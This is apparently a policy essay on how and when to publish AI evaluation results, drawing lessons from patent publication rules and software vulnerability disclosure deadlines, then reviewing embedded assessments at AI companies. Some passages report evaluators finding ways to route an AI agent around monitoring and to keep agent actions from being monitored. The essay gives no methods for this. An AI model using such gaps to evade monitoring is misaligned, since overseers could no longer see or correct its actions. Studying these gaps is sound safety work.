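Researchers will struggle to run event studies on AI evaluations until OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, because a finding about one Google model is unlikely to move Alphabet's share price much. In the meantime, they could compare the change in a model's traffic after an evaluation is published with the decline expected from the model's age alone.

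## Patent applications: what an eighteen-month delay does to competition

Researchers who study bank disclosure have mostly set aside the loss of secrets to competitors. Patents are a better place to study that loss, because patent applications contain technical detail that rivals have good reason to read, and because in 2000 the United States changed when most applications first become public.

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for up to 20 years from the application date. In return, the inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to make and use it.

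### The rule and the opt-out

The US Patent and Trademark Office used to keep every application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. As a result, rivals can now read many applications that later fail.

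*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) describes the political dispute over early publication. Congress complained that American researchers couldn't learn what foreign competitors were working on until a US patent came out, and that they wasted money duplicating that work. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

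The opponents won an opt-out. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant can keep an application secret until grant by certifying when filing that it has not sought and will not seek a patent in any country that publishes at 18 months. This can extend secrecy well beyond 18 months, since half of the applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to become patents, and a tenth took more than 61.

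Applicants who accept publication also get some protection while they wait for a patent. Once the office grants it, the owner can claim reasonable royalties from anyone who used the invention after publication, if the granted claims are substantially identical to the published ones.

The change makes a good natural experiment, meaning an outside event that alters conditions for some people and not others. Europe already published applications at 18 months, so European patents show what would have happened without the law. Inventors who did not want their applications published could ask to keep them secret, so they had little reason to rush their filings or give up on patenting. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, checked for such behavior and found almost no sudden change in the kinds of inventions filed around the date the law took effect.

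### Who chose secrecy

Most inventors who could keep their applications secret did not. Graham and Hegde (2015) examined 1.81 million applications filed from 1996 to 2005 that became patents. About half the applicants also filed abroad, so they could not opt out of publication. After the law took effect, about 85% of the rest accepted publication at 18 months.

Small American inventors, the people the opt-out was meant for, were barely more likely to use it than large American companies (16.9% against 16.4%). They used it least for their most important work. Of their 198 patents in the top 1% by later citations, only one had been kept secret until it was granted.

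This evidence has some weaknesses. Publication is the default, and applicants have to request secrecy on the day they file, so some small inventors may not have known to ask. Graham and Hegde reply that the application form makes the choice obvious. Secrecy also slightly distorts their measure of importance, because a patent that stays hidden for longer has less time to collect citations. Their other measures gave the same result for small inventors but not for large American companies, which were more likely to keep paying renewal fees on patents that had been secret. Large companies may therefore have saved secrecy for some of their more valuable inventions. Finally, the inventors who care most about secrecy may never apply for a patent.

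### What rivals learned

Hegde and colleagues studied 316,563 American applications that had a European "twin", an application for the same invention. They counted citations, the references from later patents to earlier ones, as a rough sign that knowledge had spread. If citations to American patents rose from 10 to 13 after the law while citations to their European twins rose from 10 to 11, they would attribute two of the three extra American citations to the law.

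By this method, earlier publication raised citations over ten years by 14.7% and shortened the wait for a patent's first few citations by 25% to 29%. Citations over the first three years fell slightly, possibly because that period was counted from grant for older patents, and patents usually attract attention when they are granted.

Two checks support the idea that inventors were learning from the published applications. Companies' citations to their own earlier patents, which they could always read, did not rise consistently. Citations to patents granted within 18 months, which the law did not affect, did not rise.

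The size of the effect is a little surprising, since anyone could already read the European twin. Hegde and colleagues argue that inventors search mainly in their own country's records. In a separate comparison with Japanese twins, which most American inventors could not read, the wait for a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% in the matching European comparison. An agency deciding where to post an AI evaluation should remember that a public document can still reach few of the people who could use it.

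Baruffaldi and Simeth looked for a sudden jump in citations to inventions filed on or after November 29, 2000, using 160,232 inventions from the year before and the year after. Publishing one year sooner raised citations by 11% to 19%, depending on when they started counting. The jump remained when they narrowed the window to a month on either side.

The extra citations came mostly from inventors in closely related technologies. Citations from the most similar inventions rose 9%, while those from the least similar showed no clear change. Citations increased about twice as much in patents handled by outside law firms, which specialize in searching the records, as in patents handled by companies' own lawyers. Early disclosure mainly helped people who already followed new patents and knew how to search for them.

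Earlier publication also helped less in some industries. Publishing a year earlier raised citations by 15% for "discrete" technologies such as chemicals, where a single patent can describe most of a product, but by only 9.3% for "complex" ones such as computers, where the description is spread across many patents. A frontier AI model is more like a complex technology, so a rival would probably learn less from one published document than from a drug patent.

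### Avoiding the same work

If two companies are secretly solving the same problem, one of them is likely to waste its effort. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether earlier publication reduces this waste. A patent examiner rejects part of a later application if an earlier patent shows that the idea is old or obvious. The researchers counted these rejections and traced each to the earlier patent that caused it. Across three methods, patents published sooner caused between 2.9% and 14.3% fewer rejections.

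Rejections fell, and so did the number of later applications that failed altogether because of an earlier patent, which suggests that inventors changed more than the wording of their claims. Fewer rejections alone would not prove that anyone saved research money, because a lawyer who has read a rival's application can write narrower claims for work the client has already finished.

Hegde and colleagues found a similar pattern in the technical categories that examiners assign to patents. They compared each patent with later ones in the same narrow field. Overlap fell by about 2% among the most similar pairs and rose by 12% among moderately similar ones. Inventors apparently drew more on related work but duplicated it less.

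Publication can also lead a rival to license an invention. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical companies became significantly more likely to license an invention before the patent office had granted the patent.

The public does not always benefit when firms avoid duplicating each other's research, however. Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, argue that patenting improvements to existing technology helps competitors cooperate on it, which raises their profits but reduces their investment in technology that might replace it. Some of the saving from reduced duplication may therefore come with weaker competition.

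### Did companies invest less?

The evidence on research spending is contradictory. Hegde and colleagues found that companies with greater exposure to the law raised their research and development (R&D) spending by about 4%. Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, found that affected firms cut their R&D intensity (spending relative to the size of the business) by 10% to 13%. Both studies used companies' financial accounts to examine the same law.

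A later paper, *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021), suggests why they disagree. It separated the effect of rivals' disclosures from the effect of a firm's own, and found that innovation rose at firms whose rivals revealed more and fell at firms whose own secrets came out sooner.

| Study | Which firms count as affected | Result after the law |
|---|---|---|
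| Hegde and colleagues | Firms in technologies where patents had been slow to appear | R&D spending up about 4% for a typical difference in exposure |
| Valentine | Firms whose own patents had taken more than 18 months to appear | R&D intensity down 10% to 13% |
| Kim and Valentine | Firms whose rivals revealed more | Innovation up |
| Kim and Valentine | Firms whose own secrets came out sooner | Innovation down |

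In a technology with slow patents, a company's rivals also had to reveal their work sooner, so Hegde and colleagues' measure captures both the gain and the loss. Valentine sorted firms by their own delays, which gives more weight to the loss. This difference probably explains part of the gap. The dot-com boom also ended in the middle of both study periods. Both papers include attempts to rule out its influence, but it is hard to be sure they succeeded. The positive estimate for R&D intensity, as opposed to total spending, also varies with which companies Hegde and colleagues include.

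Valentine's results for smaller firms come closest to what the laureates feared. Smaller firms cut their R&D intensity, while the largest quarter of firms did not. The smaller firms also produced fewer patents per dollar of research and lost market share while the largest firms gained it. This is hard to reconcile with Graham and Hegde's finding that small inventors rarely chose secrecy, but the two groups differ. Many of Graham and Hegde's small inventors were individuals or tiny companies, while Valentine's firms all patented regularly. The Congressional Research Service concluded that nobody could state the act's effect on small inventors with great precision, and that still seems fair.

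Family-controlled companies may have reacted more strongly than others. *Early Patent Disclosure and R&D Investment in Family Firms* (Hussinger and Issah, 2024) found that family firms in the S&P 500 reduced R&D relative to other companies in the index, especially when the founding generation was in charge. But the study counts 1999 as the first year of the new regime, although the rule applied only to applications filed from late November 2000, so some of the change it measures may have come before publication could have caused it.

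The fixed date also affects investors. IESE Business School describes short-term investors who buy a company's shares before an expected patent disclosure and sell them afterward. Heavy trading after the disclosure may therefore reflect these investors selling rather than new confidence in the company. A fixed embargo on AI evaluation results would give traders a similar date to plan around once the developers' shares are publicly traded.

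### What a rival could learn from an AI evaluation

A competitor usually gets much less from an AI evaluation than from a patent, because a patent has to explain how to make something, while an evaluation mostly reports what a finished model does. The size of the difference depends on the part of the report. No one seems to have measured this for AI, so the ranking below is a judgment.

| Part of the report | What a competitor could learn | Commercial case for delay |
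|---|---|---|
| Headline score | How good the model is | Weak once the model is on sale |
| Weaknesses | Which failures to look for in its own model | Weak |
| Methods of eliciting ability | How to get more out of its own model | Moderate |
| Training details | How to build a similar model | Strong |

A rival learns almost nothing from the headline score of a model that is already on sale, because it can buy access and test the model itself. Rivals learn more from the score of an unreleased model, because it shows that somebody has reached a certain level. They may then spend more to reach that level too.

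Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. They can be valuable because a rival could apply them to its own product the same day. The developer's claim to secrecy depends on who invented them. If government testers invented a better method, the developer has no obvious right to keep it from competitors, and other testers need it to check the result. The claim is much stronger if the testers borrowed the developer's internal tools.

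The patent evidence on duplication is most relevant to evaluation results that reveal weaknesses. If testers publish a finding that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards, every other developer can check for the same problem without discovering it themselves, which benefits both those developers and their customers. Protecting the first developer's lead does not justify delaying publication of such a finding, though security may.

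Training details most closely resemble the contents of a patent. The public rarely needs them to understand a test result, so an evaluator can usually leave them out of the public report.

Companies that have to publish by a certain date may publish something less useful. Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, used text analysis to show that firms with the most to lose responded to the 18-month rule by obscuring the business information in their patents. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, compared patents from examiners who were more and less lenient about unclear descriptions, since applicants are assigned to examiners largely by chance. Patents from the lenient examiners had worse descriptions and led to significantly less later innovation. An AI law that sets a publication date but lets the developer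 decide how much to explain could run into the same problem.

### Disclosure without a patent

The biggest difference between the two cases is that a patent applicant reveals an invention in exchange for the right to stop others from using it. The applicant can also claim royalties for use that began soon after publication. An AI developer that undergoes a mandated evaluation gets no such right, so if the report reveals a useful method, competitors can adopt it for free.

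Patent applicants choose to apply and could keep their inventions as trade secrets instead, but AI developers under a mandate have no such choice. The fact that 85% of inventors accepted early publication is therefore weak evidence of how AI companies would feel about it.

The closest parallel to delayed disclosure of AI evaluation results is a patent application that is published at 18 months and then fails, so the applicant has disclosed its invention to rivals without getting a patent. Graham and Hegde found that only 9.3% of applicants who later abandoned their applications had asked to keep them secret, but most applicants in this group presumably expected to get a patent when they chose whether to ask.

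An eighteen-month delay doesn't suit AI evaluation results either. It is less than a tenth of a patent's maximum life, but far longer than most frontier AI models stay current.

A much shorter delay could give developers some of the protection that patent applicants have. In many countries, an inventor who publishes an idea before applying for a patent loses the right to one. A few weeks' notice would let a developer apply to patent any eligible method that the report was about to reveal. This would not help much with training methods, since patents on them would be hard to enforce because a company can rarely see what happens inside a rival's data centers. Redaction protects those methods better than any delay that ends in full publication.

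## Software flaws: deadlines that give time for a fix

People who find security flaws in software usually wait weeks or months before publishing them, so that the maker can fix them before attackers read about them. The same reasoning applies to some AI evaluation results.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The finder publishes the details after the vendor releases a fix, or when a deadline counted from the date of the report passes without one.

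For more than a decade before they set deadlines, Google's researchers reported flaws to vendors privately and let them choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. A vendor that controls the date has little reason to hurry, because a secret flaw does it no harm until someone attacks its customers.

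CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of software flaws from finders to vendors, publishes the flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the patch requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC defends publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that someone else often would. Finders who don't expect orderly disclosure may publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

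From 2021 to November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule known as "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. If it did not, Project Zero published on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor had committed to a fix within that time. Google made larger exceptions in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws that it kept private for 216 days.

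In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, explained that phone makers may not know that a chip supplier has a fix they should be passing on to customers. He argued that attackers learn almost nothing from knowing that a flaw exists, because all complex software has flaws. The team was still updating its public list of reported flaws on November 3, 2026. An AI testing body could publish a similar list of finished tests.

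### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

As of July 2025, Project Zero's records listed 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before the deadline. The figures are more detailed for the period since February 2015, when the 14-day extension began.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed during the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

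On day 90, 298 of these flaws were still open, and vendors fixed 80% of them in the next two weeks. This suggests the deadline mattered, although some of those fixes were probably already due in a vendor's monthly update.

Google has no comparison group, so it can't tell how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline. It reports that one vendor's response time became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But Google chose those examples, and both vendors may have been improving anyway. Google also acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other fixes.

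Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) offer more independent evidence. Using CERT/CC's records, they found that vendors released patches faster once a flaw was public. This is an effect of publication, not of an upcoming deadline, but a vendor that would have to rush after publication has good reason to finish its patch before then.

There is less evidence on attacks. Google says attackers reuse the flaws it publishes without a fix about as often as those it publishes after a fix, but gives no figures. Its explanation is that a typical report covers only one step of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. This explanation was plausible when building an attack took a lot of expert work.

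### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI has made that work much easier. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a single deadline that applies whether or not a fix exists (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*). Anthropic, which uses its models to search for flaws in other people's software, announced shorter deadlines three days later.

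| Policy | Deadline if there is no fix | Full details if there is a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, new policy | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | On the same deadline |
| Anthropic, for flaws reported from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | Usually 30 days after the fix |

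*Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives Project Zero's reasons for the policy. Language models help attackers find the same flaws during the embargo and work out an attack from a patch almost as soon as the patch is released. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

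How much a shorter deadline helps depends on how likely attackers are to rediscover a flaw. Suppose the chance that an attacker finds a given secret flaw is 0.1% a day. The flaw then has a 91% chance of staying secret for 90 days and a 97% chance of staying secret for 30, so a shorter deadline gains little. If the daily chance is 1%, those figures fall to 40% and 74%. These daily rates are invented, and neither company has published a real one. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", without a number.

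Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold a flaw's details for a month after it is fixed. Google considers the delay useless because attackers can study the patch, so only defenders are left without the details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the delay to give users time to install the fix. Google seems to have the better argument for open-source software, where the patch is public code. But Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a similar delay for flaws that outsiders find in the company's own products. Under this new rule, Google will automatically publish reports that earned larger rewards, and no sooner than 30 days after a fix.

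Faster attacks also make it more dangerous to publish an unfixed flaw, which weakens Google's old reassurance. A shorter deadline protects users only if vendors can meet it. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

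Google has decided to shorten the deadline in stages, so before cutting it to 30 days, it will at least be able to see whether the share of flaws published without a fix jumps when the deadline falls to 60.

### Anthropic's ledger and the repair backlog

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic gave these totals for November 2, 2026.

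| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws its models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck was much harsher. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in early September. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

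KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws and VulnCheck counts 217. Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck used only the status shown in the ledger. The share of reported flaws with a fix is about 12% by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

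Both figures are low, but they don't show that deadlines have failed. More than 60% of the ledger's entries appeared after early September, so many of the reports had probably not reached the 90-day deadline then in force.

VulnCheck also noted that duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and probably misread this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates mean that Anthropic's models report the same flaw repeatedly, which wastes maintainers' time but does not show whether attackers have found it.

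The volume of reports from all sources has led the curl project, whose software transfers data between computers, to end the private period for fixing less severe flaws. Since October 26, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that curl had published, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

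Those who find flaws can also fall behind on publishing them. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, June 2026) found ten flaws that Anthropic had not yet published after its own 90-day period had passed, and 168 more that were approaching that deadline. Extensions may explain some of the ten, but publishing flaws after a deadline requires staff, just as fixing them does.

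So far, attackers have exploited two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring, but many of the flaws are recent, and there is no matching group of unpublished flaws to compare them with.

When Anthropic records a finding in the ledger, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full text. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the text, but changing a single word would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can confirm that it matches what the company recorded. An agency could do the same with a confidential evaluation report on the day the test ended, and a reader years later could check that nobody had softened it. However, a hash can't force anyone to release the report, and it can't reveal findings left out of the ledger.

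### Weaknesses that take years to repair

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses too deep to fix within a 90-day deadline. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected.

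The fix is for everyone to move to the newer standards. American and British authorities have set a goal of completing the move by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. Publishing the methods after 90 days would expose every organization that had not yet moved. CERT/CC's policy allows more time when a fix requires a new standard.

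AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week for disclosing such findings carefully but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

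Goldwasser's argument also implies that if adversaries can find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods only delays them. The companies' statement gives no date or event for releasing the methods, and until then outside cryptographers can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

Anthropic handled a separate, less dangerous result differently. It gave its papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. Independent researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

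Even that two-week delay produced a scare. On November 26 the journal *Nature* reported a rumor that AI had broken internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating about one of the most widely used methods, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Meanwhile, a group of respected cryptographers had launched a website promising a statement. A promise of unspecified news from such experts invites speculation, though Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. Project Zero's early notices leave less to guess because they name a product and a date. Eurasia Review recommends short, dated statements of what experts know, what remains confidential and what people should do.

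The NSA has also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. New encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied.

### What counts as a fix for an AI model

A repair deadline makes sense only if someone can make the repair. Some AI evaluation findings easily meet that condition. The setting that let METR's researcher route an agent around Anthropic's monitoring was an ordinary software bug, so the usual deadlines suit it. UK AISI's week of cleanup after the Mythos 5 test was also a repair, but to other people's systems.

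A deadline works even better for weak safeguards in a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can change the safeguard for every user at once. Users don't need an extra month to install a fix. Thirty days would be a reasonable starting point, although no one has tested it on AI safeguards. At the rate in Vercel's usage data, the details would lose about 39% of their value over 30 days, compared with 77% over 90 days. The headline finding could come out immediately.

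It is harder to tell when a safeguard is fixed than when a bug is. A filter that blocks the testers' exact wording may miss a paraphrase, so the testers should make new attempts before anyone declares the problem solved. The developer and the testers could argue for months about whether the fix works, so there is good reason to follow Project Zero and set a final disclosure date that doesn't depend on their agreement.

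The same weakness may exist in other companies' models. If the tester publishes once the first developer has fixed its model, the others are exposed. Anthropic's policy for flaws that affect many software projects is to notify all of them and help them respond before publishing. An AI tester could likewise start the countdown to publication only after telling every developer it believes is affected.

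A dangerous AI ability differs from a software flaw because there may be nothing to patch. A model that is good at finding software flaws is working as intended, and defenders want the same skill. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests or limit who may use it, but these measures only restrict access to the ability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. A month later, it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

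The time Anthropic gained went into repairing other people's software and did not make the model any less capable. The useful deadline for a finding like this is the day another developer releases a model with the same ability, which nobody can set in advance. Keeping the main finding secret would also be self-defeating, because banks and hospitals can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard of. The tester should announce the ability promptly and withhold any instructions for misusing it, much as the Frontier Model Forum proposes for biological risks.

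Testers of open-weight models should report their findings before the developer releases the weights, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. After release, the developer can offer a safer version, but anyone who has downloaded the dangerous one can keep it, so a repair deadline would no longer give time for a fix.

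## Proposed ways to release AI evaluation results

Proposals for releasing AI evaluation results mostly specify how much an evaluator may publish and who may remove passages, and they cover publication dates in less detail. In software security, the people who find flaws usually set the publication date and give the vendor little say over the text.

### Four levels of disclosure

The most detailed proposal comes from Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research group. It covers embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its own risk staff. The public could get any of four things from such an assessment.

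| Level | What the public gets | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No sign that a review took place | Exposes no weakness or secret | No outside pressure to fix anything |
| Statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Confirms that somebody looked | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
| Summary | Scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Less to write and check | Readers can't judge the evidence |
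| Detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence and open questions | Outsiders can check the reasoning | More to redact, which can cause delay |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. Before publication, the developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for narrow redactions of sensitive material. The evaluator would keep control of the text and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and its reasons for rejecting the others.

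Quarterly reporting is slow for findings about a particular model. A finding made at a random point in a 91-day quarter waits about 45 days on average for the next report. If its value to buyers halves every six weeks, as in Vercel's usage data, it loses an average of 48% of that value before anyone outside can read it. Findings about a company's management probably stay useful longer. But Charnock and colleagues argue that internal systems change fast enough to need evaluators there continuously, which is also a reason to publish short notices between the quarterly reports.

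Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer reduce a report to a bare statement that a review took place. Suppose ten developers accept assessments on those terms, four get bad results, and all four use the clause. The public then sees six favorable reports and four bare statements. Readers who know about the clause will assume the worst about any developer that uses it, even to protect a real secret, while other readers may find the statement reassuring. The clause removes the findings people most need. Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their recommendations and want a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

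### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

As recently as June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under much weaker terms than these. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the account of the evaluation before METR could publish it (METR, 2026).

By October, METR had a better arrangement at Anthropic. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted text. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits.

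These terms apply only to METR so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. If SecureBio publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit found nothing new or Anthropic refused approval.

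A separate METR project showed that a company can limit what an evaluator discloses by redacting details, even when it can't change the conclusions. On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had supplied the internal data from mid-August to late October, so METR published soon after receiving the last of it. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates.

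Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too. These reasons are reasonable, but they weaken as rivals work out the same methods. It would therefore be better to set a date for restoring the redacted passages than to remove them permanently.

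OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. This gives OpenAI less control over timing than a right to delay publication would, provided assessors can refuse a request without losing future access.

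The terms differ by assessor, and the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

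Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests for behavior such as deception. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some of what it learns.

| Engagement | What the evaluator can publish | What the company controls |
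|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | An account of the test | Approval of the text |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Findings, without approval | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Findings, with approval | Whether anything comes out |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Two reports | Redactions of confidential material, and confirmation of what staff said |
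| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Findings, but not about internal-only models | Redactions of confidential material |

Critics object more to the assessors' limited access than to the publication terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for having the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Such control also affects disclosure, because a company has less need to redact evaluators'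 reports if it can limit what the evaluators see.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI gives some idea of the delays to expect. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined the company's system for monitoring its AI agents from July 21 to August 11. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, 72 days after the exercise ended. By then OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The delay may have protected OpenAI while it made the patches, but the evaluators had not verified them, so readers had to take the company's word. The evaluators' agreement also barred them from disclosing which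 passages OpenAI had removed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. They committed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the auditors' reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding.

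*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's four commitments, none of which includes publishing an auditor's findings. The accord also had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates and lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

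| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

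The roadmap is the only item the companies have agreed to announce. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies only "aim" to hold the January meeting, according to White House wording reported by CNA (2026). An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month to prepare for it.

Some findings may be published anyway. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Those assessors can publish, but this depends on their contracts with OpenAI. Another signatory could keep its promise by using an auditor who reports only to the board.

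### Tiers, and results before and after safeguards

The embedded assessments mostly examine how companies manage their models. For tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Frontier Model Forum sorts a report's contents by who should read them.

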